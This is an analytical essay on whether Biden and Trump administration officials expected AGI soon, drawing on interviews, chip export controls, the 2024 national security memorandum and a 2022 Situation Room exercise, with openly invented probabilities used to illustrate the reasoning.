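It is less clear which way officials' lack of practice pushed their views. People who use a chatbot every day see it summarise a long report well and then invent a source. Officials who see only demonstrations mostly miss such errors, and may overrate the technology. But daily users also notice when a task that failed in March works in September, and officials without that experience may not realise how fast the tools are improving. Sullivan could have made both mistakes at different times.

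### Whether they heard the other side

Officials therefore often judged claims about AGI through people who already believed them or had a product to sell. They risked mistaking repetition for confirmation. Suppose that in one month Ellen Marsh, the invented deputy national security adviser, hears from her technology aide, a company head and an investor that AGI could arrive by 2027. If the aide was persuaded by a paper that the company's researchers wrote, and the investor by the company head, all three opinions come from the same company.

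Sullivan replies that he "really tried to cast a very wide net". Besides the company heads, he says, he met investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical about AI. He also favours what he calls the debate method, in which people with opposing views argue in front of the official and identify where they agree and disagree, and the official then has to decide.

A debate between two experts is a good way to find out whether they disagree about the facts or only about terms, which matters a great deal with AGI. But a non-expert still has to decide a technical question, and the result depends on who picks the debaters. Sullivan recommended the method in general terms and didn't describe any debate about when AGI would arrive. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* mentions the closest example, a 2022 Situation Room exercise on how an AI race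 with China might turn out, possibly including the arrival of AGI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had heard from sceptics as well as people who expected rapid progress. He described these conversations in a speech at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024, launching Biden's memorandum on AI (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Over four years, he said, he had asked scientists, entrepreneurs, company heads, researchers, engineers and civil society advocates what to expect next, and they disagreed. Some thought AI would keep improving exponentially, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that putting existing systems to use would matter most for the foreseeable future. He said the government had to be ready for the whole range.

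He said this in office, before anyone was asking him to defend his record, and it closely matches what he told Labenz ten months later. His remarks are strong evidence that by late 2024 he knew both positions well enough to explain them fairly. He still describes the experts as split, and after leaving office he told PBS that there was a "robust debate" among them about large language models.

The speech is weaker evidence that the sceptics had much influence. Sullivan didn't name any of them, or say when or how often he met them. The believers worked down the hall and could go to him directly, while a sceptical professor might have got an hour with him. Andreessen's advice is also weak evidence of the sceptics' influence, since he disagreed with Sullivan about what to do with AI, not about how soon AGI would come.

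A lopsided source can also be right. The people who said in 2021 that more computing power would keep making AI better have since been right about a great deal, and Sullivan would have learned very little if he had refused to listen to anyone with a stake in the answer. He lacked someone who understood the technology as well as the companies did and had no stake in whether AGI was near. Neither he nor Buchanan mentions anyone in government making an independent estimate of when it would arrive.

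## Whether AGI shaped the chip export controls and the 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's two biggest decisions about AI were to restrict chip sales to China in October 2022 and to issue the memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed in October 2024. If senior officials ever acted on a belief that AGI was near, they most likely did so in one of these decisions.

### What the controls restricted

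Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and the factories that make them need extremely complex machines from a few countries. The Commerce Department restricted China's access to both the chips and the machines.

The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips or computers containing them, and exporters could expect a refusal in most cases. The rule also covered some chips that foreign companies made with American technology, and goods meant for Chinese supercomputers.

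The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement listed the department's thresholds for the machines. Exporters needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory making advanced processors (16 or 14 nanometres or below), working memory of 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory in person.

Someone worried only about AGI would have written a slightly different list from this one. Flash storage matters much less than processors for training AI. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, matters a great deal, but Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration did not restrict it until a couple of years later. He would restrict it sooner if he were doing it again. The officials may have left it out at first only because they were still learning which parts mattered.

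### The reasons officials gave in 2022

The government openly cited AI as a reason for the controls from the first day. In the rule, the bureau noted that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for purposes that threatened American interests. But the purposes it listed included jamming radar, planning military operations and watching citizens, and its "immediate concerns" were about what China had already shown it could do. Someone worried about AGI would have been more concerned with what Chinese companies might build in five years.

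The officials in charge spoke in the same way. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, said his "north star" was keeping technology with military uses away from China's armed forces and security services. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, mentioned China's AI ambitions, then said the country was using its computing power for surveillance and military modernisation.

Tarun Chhabra, one of the White House staff who had arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, explained the administration's thinking in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a week before the controls came out. He said the White House was looking for technologies that a rival would find very hard to copy, because there was no point in restricting something China could reproduce overnight. His main example was chipmaking machines. He also said the United States could no longer be content to stay a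 couple of generations ahead and had to "extend absolute advantage". Sullivan had announced this change two weeks earlier, in a speech calling for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

The White House must have had broader reasons than AGI for wanting the largest possible lead, although people who thought that whoever built AGI first might gain a decisive advantage would want one too. Chhabra named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as three families of technology in which leadership was crucial. He included AI in computing only "to some degree", and nobody expects clean energy technology to produce AGI.

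But the reasons officials publish are a poor guide to what they privately think. An export rule needs a national security or foreign policy reason that will survive complaints from companies and questions from allies. "China uses these chips to design missiles" is a much better reason of that kind than "we think a machine may soon do most human work". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), which announced an update to the controls, still gave China's military modernisation as the main reason. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and Sullivan says that language models had changed how officials thought about the controls. If the official reason stayed the same while their thinking changed, the reason published in 2022 is weak evidence of what they thought then.

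### How Buchanan and Sullivan explain the controls now

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Buchanan whether the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, had been an AGI policy. Buchanan said it wasn't one "at all" but a supply chain policy, which a person could support without believing in AGI or even in very powerful AI. His account is easy to believe, because he took no credit for the law and Chhabra had said much the same at Brookings while the administration was preparing to spend the money. Chhabra wanted some of it to go to memory and older "legacy" chips, which would be an odd choice if the subsidy were meant for AGI.

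Buchanan was more careful about the export controls, saying they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and that officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses, before even considering really powerful AI. He added that everything in that justification was completely true.

Buchanan was describing the case that officials made and arguing that it holds up, but all of it can be true without being the reason he wanted the controls. His account of how the controls came about starts with the advances in AI that had convinced his group by 2020, then describes two years of getting them into place.

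Concern about nuclear weapons was also much older than the controls. According to the rule, Commerce blacklisted four Chinese organisations in 2015 because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear explosives. So that concern alone doesn't explain why the government went so much further in 2022. It may explain part of the change, because in 2021 American intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, a forecast the bureau cited in the rule. But Buchanan's story most naturally suggests that he and his colleagues wanted the controls mainly because of AI, and that nuclear weapons were a sound additional reason that persuaded more people.

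That still leaves a gap between AI and AGI, since Buchanan's argument about computing power didn't depend on AGI coming soon.

Sullivan gave Labenz a more general explanation on The Cognitive Revolution. He said the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could turn into a military or intelligence advantage. Generative AI and large language models, he said, then affected how officials understood that advantage and made them "think differently" about what to restrict. He seems to mean that language models became a factor after the original decision, which is consistent with the controls coming before ChatGPT.

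Yet in the same conversation, in the summer of 2025, he defended the controls in terms of AGI. He asked whether AGI was coming, who would develop it first and for what purpose, and said he wanted the United States to win that race. In January 2026 he told The Verge that the administration had restricted chips "for use for training of frontier AI models". Someone who read only that interview would assume this had been the purpose from the start.

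Labenz also remembered the public case for the controls changing, from denying China a few military applications, to stopping it from building frontier models, to making sure that America could run ten times as many AI workers. Sullivan replied that the goal had always been a national security advantage. That is probably true, but the goal is broad enough to cover all three arguments.

### The Situation Room exercise

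The best evidence that AGI was on the White House's agenda in 2022 comes from TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, an August 2025 article by Billy Perrigo. Sullivan told Perrigo that he had started planning across several agencies that year for the possibility that AGI would arrive. Officials met in the Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in an AI race, "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, as did OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The details are secret, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended.

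If this account is accurate, it meets the standard for planning, the third of the four degrees of taking AGI seriously. A national security adviser would need a stronger reason than an interesting remark from a company head to bring six departments and offices together. This also happened in 2022, when very few people in government were thinking about AGI.

The account has some weaknesses. The claim that the process was meant to prepare for AGI is Perrigo's paraphrase, and his direct quotations from Sullivan about the meetings describe a race. The Verge describes a wider exercise that ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI", which makes AGI an extreme case that may have come up rather than the purpose of the meetings. It is also possible that people in the room said "advanced AI" in 2022, and that Sullivan or a journalist replaced it with the more fashionable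 "AGI" three years later.

The two articles don't corroborate each other either, because Sullivan is the only first-hand source in both. The Verge's interviewer, Tina Nguyen, raised the exercise because she had read about it in TIME.

Nguyen asked Sullivan whether officials had ever considered a future in which the industry's interests won out over the government's. He admitted that they hadn't imagined the United States rolling back its own export controls. Their scenarios presumed "continuity of the export control policy". If he was describing the 2022 meetings, the administration must already have imposed the controls or at least been planning on them. Officials were then exploring how a race would go with the controls in place, so the exercise can't have given them the idea. But Sullivan says only that the process began in 2022. It may have continued for years, and he may have been remembering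 later meetings.

An exercise in March 2022 that ended with China building AGI first would be a plausible cause of the export controls that October. If the exercise took place in December, after the biggest decision had been made, it would show only that Sullivan took AGI seriously enough to plan for it.

### What the 2024 memorandum ordered

By the time Biden signed the memorandum in 2024, AI was no longer a niche subject. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that his October 2023 executive order on AI had required the memorandum, which was nearly 40 pages long.

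The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) consists mostly of tasks with deadlines. Biden told the AI Safety Institute to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and with the developers' cooperation. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run secret tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to do something similar for nuclear risks. Within 90 days, officials had to recommend changes to intelligence priorities so that spies would pay more attention to foreign threats against American AI companies. Other orders dealt with visas for skilled workers, permits for data centres and power lines, and the rules for buying AI.

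Neither the statement of policy nor the orders mention AGI or a date by which it might arrive. The closest Biden's drafters came to a forecast was to write that certainty about technological change was impossible, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating", so AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". They did not say where that progress would lead. They defined a "frontier AI model", their term for the best systems, by comparison with the other models of its day.

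One order does address something close to the worries about AGI. It required tests of whether a frontier model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, and whether it could automate the development of other models that were dangerous in the same ways. The second ability is a narrow version of recursive self-improvement, an idea that Sullivan told Labenz he had trouble grasping, though someone involved in the drafting understood it well enough to ask for a test. Sullivan also told TIME that there was a distinct possibility that the darker view of AI risk was correct, and Perrigo reports that his concern had grown while he was in office. However, testing for a danger takes little effort, and a government would sensibly do it even if it thought the danger unlikely.

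The absence of AGI from the memorandum is also only weak evidence that the drafters didn't expect it. They addressed the memorandum to the Vice President and 25 other officials, from the Attorney General to the head of the National Science Foundation, any of whom could easily have objected to a disputed forecast. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which covers, among other matters, how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

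Accounts of the memorandum's purpose agree much more than accounts of the chip controls. On the day it came out, Miller and Lennett (2024) reported in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* that the administration said it would "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". Sullivan told Labenz that America led in building the best models but lagged in using them for national security, and that the memorandum directed agencies to hurry. Buchanan told Schneider that the memorandum was about changing which AI agencies used as well as getting them to use AI, and that they needed to start using the newest commercial models quickly.

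Buchanan said he was quoting from memory. The actual sentence in the memorandum contrasts wider use of AI throughout society with "a paradigm shift within the AI field". He remembered the important half correctly a year later, which is slight evidence that his memory is reliable. He does not present the memorandum as a plan for AGI.

### Why a policy that makes sense either way reveals so little

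If the chip controls were "robustly good", as Buchanan says, their existence reveals little about whether the people who wrote them expected AGI.

The chip export controls are probably weak evidence that the officials who wrote them expected AGI within five years, because worries about missiles and surveillance could have led to the same policy. Suppose that officials who expected AGI that soon would have imposed the controls 90% of the time, and that officials who didn't would have imposed them 80% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate a policy that is attractive either way. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. Someone who began by giving a 30% chance that the officials expected AGI within five years should move only to about 33% on learning that the government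 imposed the controls.

If the government had drawn up a plan in 2022 to take over the leading AI companies by 2026, that would have been strong evidence that officials expected AGI. Perhaps 40% of officials who expected AGI would have drawn up such a plan, compared with only 2% of other officials. Because the first figure is 20 times the second, the same person should go from 30% to about 90% confidence that officials expected AGI. No former official has described a plan like that.

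The controls may support the claim a little more than my invented figures suggest, because a few years' lead over China matters far more if something decisive, like the arrival of AGI, happens in that time. Labenz pointed out that the controls should hold China back for a few years, but that if AGI hasn't come by 2030, China may have had time to build its own chip industry. Buchanan accepts that the best defence of the policy is that it "buys us time".

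How far the government was willing to go is therefore more informative than the fact that it acted. It could have used its power over products containing American technology to block nearly all sales of chipmaking machines to China, as it had done with chips. Instead it negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies make many of those machines. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that officials were weighing the risk of Chinese retaliation and the need to bring allies and American companies along, and that they wanted to avoid a total technology blockade. He said they "didn't have knockdown, drag-out fights" about the tougher option. Meanwhile, according to Schneider, China's imports of the equipment doubled.

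That would be surprising if the government had thought the race might be over by 2027. Somebody senior would surely have argued that it was worth annoying the Netherlands, and Sullivan would remember the argument. It seems more likely that a few staff members wanted to go much further and their superiors had other things to protect. Buchanan says that his own view was "always maximalist".

### Three readings

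AGI may have been the real motive for the controls, with officials keeping quiet about it. But that would require Buchanan's group to have expected AGI soon in 2021 and 2022, and he says only that they expected AI to get much better. It would also make the compromises over chipmaking machines difficult to explain. Some of the evidence does fit. A small group arrived with strong views about computing power, Sullivan started asking for the largest possible lead, and at some point in 2022 he had officials game out a race that may have included AGI. They would also have had a good reason to keep quiet, since the argument would have sounded absurd to many of the people they needed to persuade.

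Alternatively, officials may have added AGI to their accounts afterwards. Sullivan's 2026 description of the controls supports this, because it sounds more like a policy about frontier AI than the "original impetus" he described in 2025. Chhabra's public remarks a week before the announcement also support it. Buchanan's account doesn't fit this reading, though. Schneider gave him an opening to say that he had seen AGI coming and built a policy around it, which would have made him look far-sighted, but he declined. He had also published the argument about computing power in 2020, so the AI motive in his account wasn't a later addition.

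AGI was probably one consideration among several, and some officials gave it more weight than others. Estevez and Kendler talked about the Chinese military and were probably sincere. Buchanan and his colleagues cared most about the future of AI, and some of them may have expected AGI before long. Sullivan wanted to stay well ahead of China in whatever turned out to matter, which might include AGI. They could all support the same rule without agreeing on, or even discussing, how soon AGI would come.

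The 2024 memorandum shows even less sign of a hidden motive than the export controls do. It plans for continued improvement in AI and includes a few tests for the more frightening possibilities, but it deals mostly with getting agencies to use AI that already existed.

The records of the Situation Room meetings could change this assessment more than any further interview. Even a dated agenda would show whether the meetings came before the controls and whether anyone was using the term AGI at the time.

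## What former Pentagon, intelligence and science officials describe

Only a handful of people brought firm views about computing power into the Biden White House. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which employ far more people, would have had to do much of the work if AGI were close. Their former officials disagree about whether it is close and about how much attention Washington was paying to the idea.

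### A capital that hadn't noticed, or couldn't stop talking

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told an audience of technologists and policymakers on 31 May 2025 that many people in Washington either didn't know AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He partly blamed people who worry about AI, including some in the room, for treating the subject as an "info hazard" because they feared that discussing AGI with Washington would make the dangers arrive faster (Beall, 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*).

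Beall said the country had perhaps 1,000 days before it faced an irreversible choice, which would put that choice in February 2028. He didn't define AGI and used the term interchangeably with superintelligence. He wanted an AGI treaty with China, Manhattan Project-scale research into controlling AI, and options for nationalising AI development in an emergency. A government that expected AGI within five years might well have had such plans already. Beall was urging officials to start making them, which is some evidence that they didn't exist, though he was speaking from outside government and might not have known about secret ones.

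Beall's description of Washington as unaware of AGI is not quite consistent with his remark later in the speech that many of the people he talks to in Congress, in industry and from both the Biden and Trump administrations tell him it is too late to stop the race. Most likely, the officials who talk to someone like Beall have already thought about AGI, and much of the rest of the capital hasn't.

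In the only memory he offered from inside the Pentagon, he was in his office in 2018, watching Xi Jinping's New Year address, when he noticed *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He and others in the department's leadership took it as a sign of how much was at stake. They could have been worried about China's ambitions in AI without considering AGI.

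Michael Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2022 to 2024 and directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, he and the defence researcher Lauren Kahn argued that Washington was talking about AGI too much. They pointed to a senator who had told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction put AGI one to three years away, a bill that would make the Pentagon set up an AGI steering committee, and a congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

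These examples don't really contradict Beall. They come from Congress and a body that advises it, and a few vocal legislators can get AGI widely discussed even if most of their colleagues ignore it. The examples also show only that people were talking about AGI, not that any department was preparing for it.

Horowitz and Kahn go further and write that Biden officials issued executive orders on AI partly because they were concerned that AGI was on the horizon. Horowitz served in that administration and thinks people exaggerate how close AGI is, so he wasn't trying to make his old colleagues look far-sighted. But he worked at the Pentagon, while the orders came from the White House, and he and Kahn don't say how they know the motive. The claim also suits their argument that Washington had become fixated on AGI.

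### What Horowitz doubts

Horowitz and Kahn thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, partly because the best language models of 2025 still had problems known since 2022, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. The point about reasoning looks much weaker now that AI systems have produced mathematical proofs, but the pair's other argument has held up better. They compared AI to electricity, which took many decades and thousands of inventors to reach most homes, and concluded that the country that adopts AI fastest will gain more than the one that builds the most impressive model.

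Horowitz had been less definite in February 2025, in an interview that ChinaTalk published in two parts, *Trump's Pivot to Putin* and *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He described himself as historically "extremely bullish" on AI in defence, and remembered when nearly everyone in Washington who cared about it could meet in one small conference room. He doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment. Once a machine can do something, he said, people stop calling it AI and call it programming, so they might still be arguing about AGI in fifteen years.

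Horowitz did not expect AI to improve slowly, however. The other guest, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, said the Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz bet that militaries were underestimating how quickly AI would get good enough, although they might be right about how long it takes to design and build an aircraft. He also said Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent believer in rapid progress, was not necessarily wrong.

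An official can expect very fast progress and still think AGI is a poor basis for policy. Horowitz and Beall disagree largely about whether AGI would work like a finish line. Beall feared that countries expecting a permanent disadvantage might attack first, for example by bombing data centres. Horowitz had already told ChinaTalk that he thought a surprise attack over AGI was very unlikely, because the attacker would have to believe that AGI brings a sudden jump in power, that coming second is worthless, and that it can tell what to hit and when. A country with a little doubt about these would find it safer to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power.

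His argument seems right about war, but someone could accept all of it and still expect a machine that can do almost any cognitive task by 2028.

He also studied the possibility despite his doubts. With researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, he edited a series that includes *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A future historian might easily assume from it that the editors believed in near-term AGI.

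### Colin Kahl's five races

Colin Kahl, Biden's under secretary of defence for policy, held a more senior post than Horowitz. In Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a podcast conversation, he introduced AGI as a term that "some in Silicon Valley" use and defined it as AI models as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Some other definitions require only the ability of a well-educated adult, so forecasts based on Kahl's definition should be later.

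Kahl sees five AI races. Countries compete to build the most advanced models, to use them throughout their economies, to supply them to the rest of the world and to adopt them inside their own governments. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which he thinks everyone should avoid. AGI belongs mainly to the first race, in which he said the United States led by a matter of months. He said China was much closer, or ahead, in almost every other race.

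He also agreed with his host, Christopher Chivvis, that competition with China is a continuing process, and said Americans had never settled how it should end. The 2022 National Defense Strategy calls China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its own progress. People who expected AGI to decide the competition within a few years would probably have described that competition differently. But a defence strategy also has to cover ships, missiles and nuclear weapons, so its wording is weak evidence of what Kahl's department thought about AI.

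### The intelligence agencies

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies needed to change as much as they had at the start of the space age, when the United States built entire agencies to put up spy satellites and find out what the Soviet Union was doing in orbit. He wasn't necessarily asking for a new agency, but he wanted change on that scale across all the existing ones.

He named former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, her colleague Charles Luftig, and David Cohen at the CIA as leaders who understood this. That doesn't show when any of them expected AGI. An intelligence chief could want a huge reorganisation simply because a machine can go through satellite photographs faster than an analyst.

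The officials had little time to act on whatever they understood. Buchanan said the 2024 memorandum gave the agencies direction and political cover, "and then we were all out by January".

Vinh Nguyen worked for more than two decades at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and became its first chief responsible AI officer. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, he said his most memorable work trip was to a private conference about two years earlier, at a resort in the mountains of Utah. Fewer than eighty people attended, including leading AI researchers and billionaires who finance the field, and they spent it discussing how to build AGI.

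Nguyen asked them how they would contain and secure it, and they said they didn't know. At the end everyone cheered for AGI, and he realized he might have joined a cult. He had no car and began to wonder how to leave.

The conference probably took place while he was still at the NSA, so one of the agency's leading AI specialists had heard the claim directly from people trying to make it come true. His own view is less clear. His question about locking the machine down suggests that he thought someone might build it, and the joke about a cult suggests that he distrusted the mood in the room, though he could easily have felt both. He was also telling a funny story at the end of an interview, and it isn't evidence of what anyone else at the NSA believed.

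Nguyen described his job as getting AI into use fast enough to compete with China while keeping it legal, secure and respectful of privacy. He said that AI was improving almost every quarter and that there was little time to secure its foundations. An official could have all of these concerns without having a view on AGI.

Nguyen no longer works in government. Buchanan says Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, got him fired. According to WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025), which relies on *New York Times* reporting, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of Nguyen and 36 other current and former officials in August 2025. The NSA's acting director had pleaded with her to spare Nguyen. Buchanan worries that the agencies have lost several of the people who understood AI best.

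A statement from the time shows more clearly how an agency can plan for AGI without predicting it. In July 2025, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. He thought it could reshape intelligence work "if it emerges", and the agency was preparing so that it wouldn't take the country by surprise. This is close to Sullivan's planning assumption, though the two men served presidents of different parties.

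### The science office

Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP for the second half of Biden's term, said in an August 2023 interview that she and the President had discussed AI several times. The interview was published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023). She said Biden was "laser-focused" on understanding what AI was and how people were using it, and then went straight to the consequences. The first things she remembered him asking about were existing uses of AI. Her account is useful because she gave it at the time, before anyone had a reason to claim that the President had foreseen AGI or doubted it.

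Arati Prabhakar, then a White House adviser, said the goal was to manage AI's risks "so that we can seize its benefits". She was speaking at a White House event on research for public purposes, covered in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025) reported on a talk she gave about those subjects in her last week in office. She has since spoken to the Harvard Kennedy School about AI and competition with China, which she called very real.

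These remarks don't show whether Prabhakar regarded AGI as something to plan for, a distraction or a marketing term. Her choice of subjects isn't a reliable guide to her view, because the science adviser is responsible for health and climate whatever she thinks about AI.

Alondra Nelson led OSTP for much of 2022, before Prabhakar. The office's best-known work on AI from that period is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out protections against unsafe automated systems, discriminatory algorithms and misuse of personal data, including in software that employers and landlords already used. OSTP published it on 4 October 2022, while another part of the White House was preparing the export controls, issued three days later, to deny China the chips for future AI models. Many people who focus on the present harms of AI dislike talk of AGI because they think it draws attention away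 from those harms, but the blueprint doesn't prove that Nelson was one of them.

### Why slow adoption isn't disbelief

On The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that cultural, bureaucratic and legal obstacles held back even the people in the Pentagon who, in his view, saw both the promise and the danger of AI. He thought overcoming them would take leadership from the White House, which he said the administration he served in had provided mainly in its later years.

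The departments' slowness doesn't show that they doubted AGI was near, because the Pentagon is slow even when its leaders badly want something. Horowitz helped drive Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles that could be useful in a war with China. To start it, the Pentagon needed to move less than a billion dollars, about 0.05% of the defence budget. This took more than 40 briefings to Congress, many of them by the deputy secretary of defence.

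The resistance also predates the arguments about near-term AGI. Jack Shanahan was the first director of Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, two early efforts to bring AI into the Pentagon, and retired in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters* describes the opposition he met when he tried to bring commercial software into the department. After leaving office, Horowitz similarly said in Gingrich 360's *AI and the U.S. Military* that adoption was slow because of a long-standing reluctance in the American armed forces.

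Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that officials partly justify their passivity by telling themselves that AGI will change everything. An official who expects a far better system in two years has an excuse not to spend three years installing the current one. Danzig is sceptical of AGI as a concept and thinks the revolution is already under way, for instance in attacking and defending software.

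A department's slowness to adopt AI may be weak evidence about whether its leaders expected AGI soon, because budget rules, lawyers and habits could slow it even if they did. Suppose a department whose leaders expected AGI soon had an 85% chance of being slow, and any other department had a 95% chance. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a department's leaders expected AGI should lower that only to about 28% on learning that the department was slow. These figures are invented, but the gap between 85% and 95% would have to be much wider for slowness to be strong evidence.

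Support for rapid adoption also doesn't show whether an official expects AGI soon. Beall wants the Pentagon to do in months what used to take years because he thinks AGI is close. Horowitz and Kahn think AGI probably isn't close, and for that reason want to spend billions of dollars on adoption. Buchanan, whose argument doesn't depend on AGI, fears that the United States will repeat the experience of Britain and France, which invented the tank during the First World War and then saw Germany use it far better in the Second.

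### What "the government believed" can mean

A claim that the government believed AGI was near could mean that this was official policy, or that most of the officials responsible for national security believed it. The 2024 memorandum would have been the natural place to state such a policy, but its main text contains no forecast of AGI. None of these witnesses says how many of their colleagues believed AGI was near. The few who give their own views disagree, and the Pentagon official whose job was emerging technology doubted it.

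The claim comes closest to being true of the small group that worked on AI policy at the White House, and even there the clearest forecast is Buchanan's alone. If Sullivan's account of his 2022 Situation Room exercise is accurate, people from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence heard their colleagues discuss an AI race there. Their attendance doesn't show whether they left persuaded or thinking much as Horowitz does.

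## What advisers who left the second Trump White House describe

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, people with very different politics from Sullivan's and Buchanan's took over AI policy. Two of them have since left their posts and spoken publicly about AGI. Dean Ball worked at OSTP from April to August 2025. David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026.

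Ball recorded the *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) on his last day in the job and gave two more interviews within weeks, so his memories were much fresher than Sullivan's or Buchanan's memories of 2022. But he still had to keep his colleagues' confidences. He said he could repeat what he had argued in meetings but not what anyone else had, so he describes his colleagues' beliefs without names and in little detail.

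### Who held the pen

Trump's staff gave OSTP the lead on the AI Action Plan in the administration's first days. Ball told Statecraft that he "held the pen" for most of the process. By late April, two or three weeks after he started, the draft was about three-quarters finished. He spent the next two and a half months negotiating it with the departments.

He sent each department only the passages that concerned it, rather than following the usual process, in which every department can comment on everything. He compares this to running 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. Other White House offices saw the whole draft about a month before publication. The departments saw the whole draft only at the very end, and he asked them to approve only their own parts. He worried about leaks and grumpy career officials blocking good ideas.

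This probably improved the plan, but it also made the plan a poor guide to what the government as a whole believed. Most departments never had a proper chance to say whether they agreed with the overall strategy, let alone with any view of AGI behind it.

Ball's influence grew in late May, when Marco Rubio, who was running both the State Department and the National Security Council, reorganised the council's staff. Much of its technology work moved to OSTP, and Ball says that anything vaguely related to AI came to him. Under Biden, the officials with the firmest views about computing power had worked on the council's staff. By the summer of 2025, Ball, who was new to government, was doing a good part of the equivalent job at OSTP, a much weaker office.

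### What Ball's colleagues believed

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Nathan Labenz asked Ball how "AGI pilled" the administration was. Ball replied that a good number of his colleagues were convinced AI would be "super transformative", while a good number of others thought it was hype that would peter out. He wouldn't estimate the ratio, because people who expected a lot from AI were more likely to end up working with him.

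Ball was right to be careful. If a fifth of the staff were believers and nearly all of them came to his meetings, he could easily have concluded that they were half the staff. "Transformative" is also a looser standard than AGI, and Ball added that believing in AGI meant very different things to different people. He thought some had accepted the argument without feeling what it would mean for their own lives.

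He was more definite that AI was the president's top technology issue. The vice-president and five cabinet secretaries joined Trump to launch the plan. But a president can prioritise AI because he wants factories, exports and a lead over China, without expecting AGI soon.

Labenz asked Ball whether anyone had argued that the country could afford more debt because AI would soon make it much richer. Ball had thought so himself but had never heard a colleague say it. An administration full of people expecting AGI by 2029 would surely have used that argument. In debates about immigration, he did hear people ask why America needed so many more workers if it was about to automate their jobs. So some officials had noticed what powerful AI might mean for other policies, at least when it supported their position.

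Ball also called the United Arab Emirates the most "AGI pilled" country in the world, which implies that his own government was less so. But he had helped negotiate a data centre agreement with the Emirates, so he had good reason to compliment them.

#### His own forecast

Ball thinks AGI is a nebulous idea. To count as true AGI, he says, a system would need a human's flexibility and "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from very few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while an AI system typically needs far more practice. He didn't think true AGI was especially close.

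But Ball did expect something enormously useful to arrive sooner. He compares human thought to a bird, which can land on a particular branch using hardly any energy. An airliner burns a great deal of fuel and needs a runway, but it has changed the world far more than a mechanical bird would have. Ball expected AI companies to build a "Cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030, and said he held this view with high conviction.

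That machine may or may not be AGI in the sense of doing almost any cognitive task. If it could do nearly everything a lawyer or an engineer does, but only after enormous amounts of training, most people would probably call it AGI, but Ball would not.

### Ten days, and January 2029

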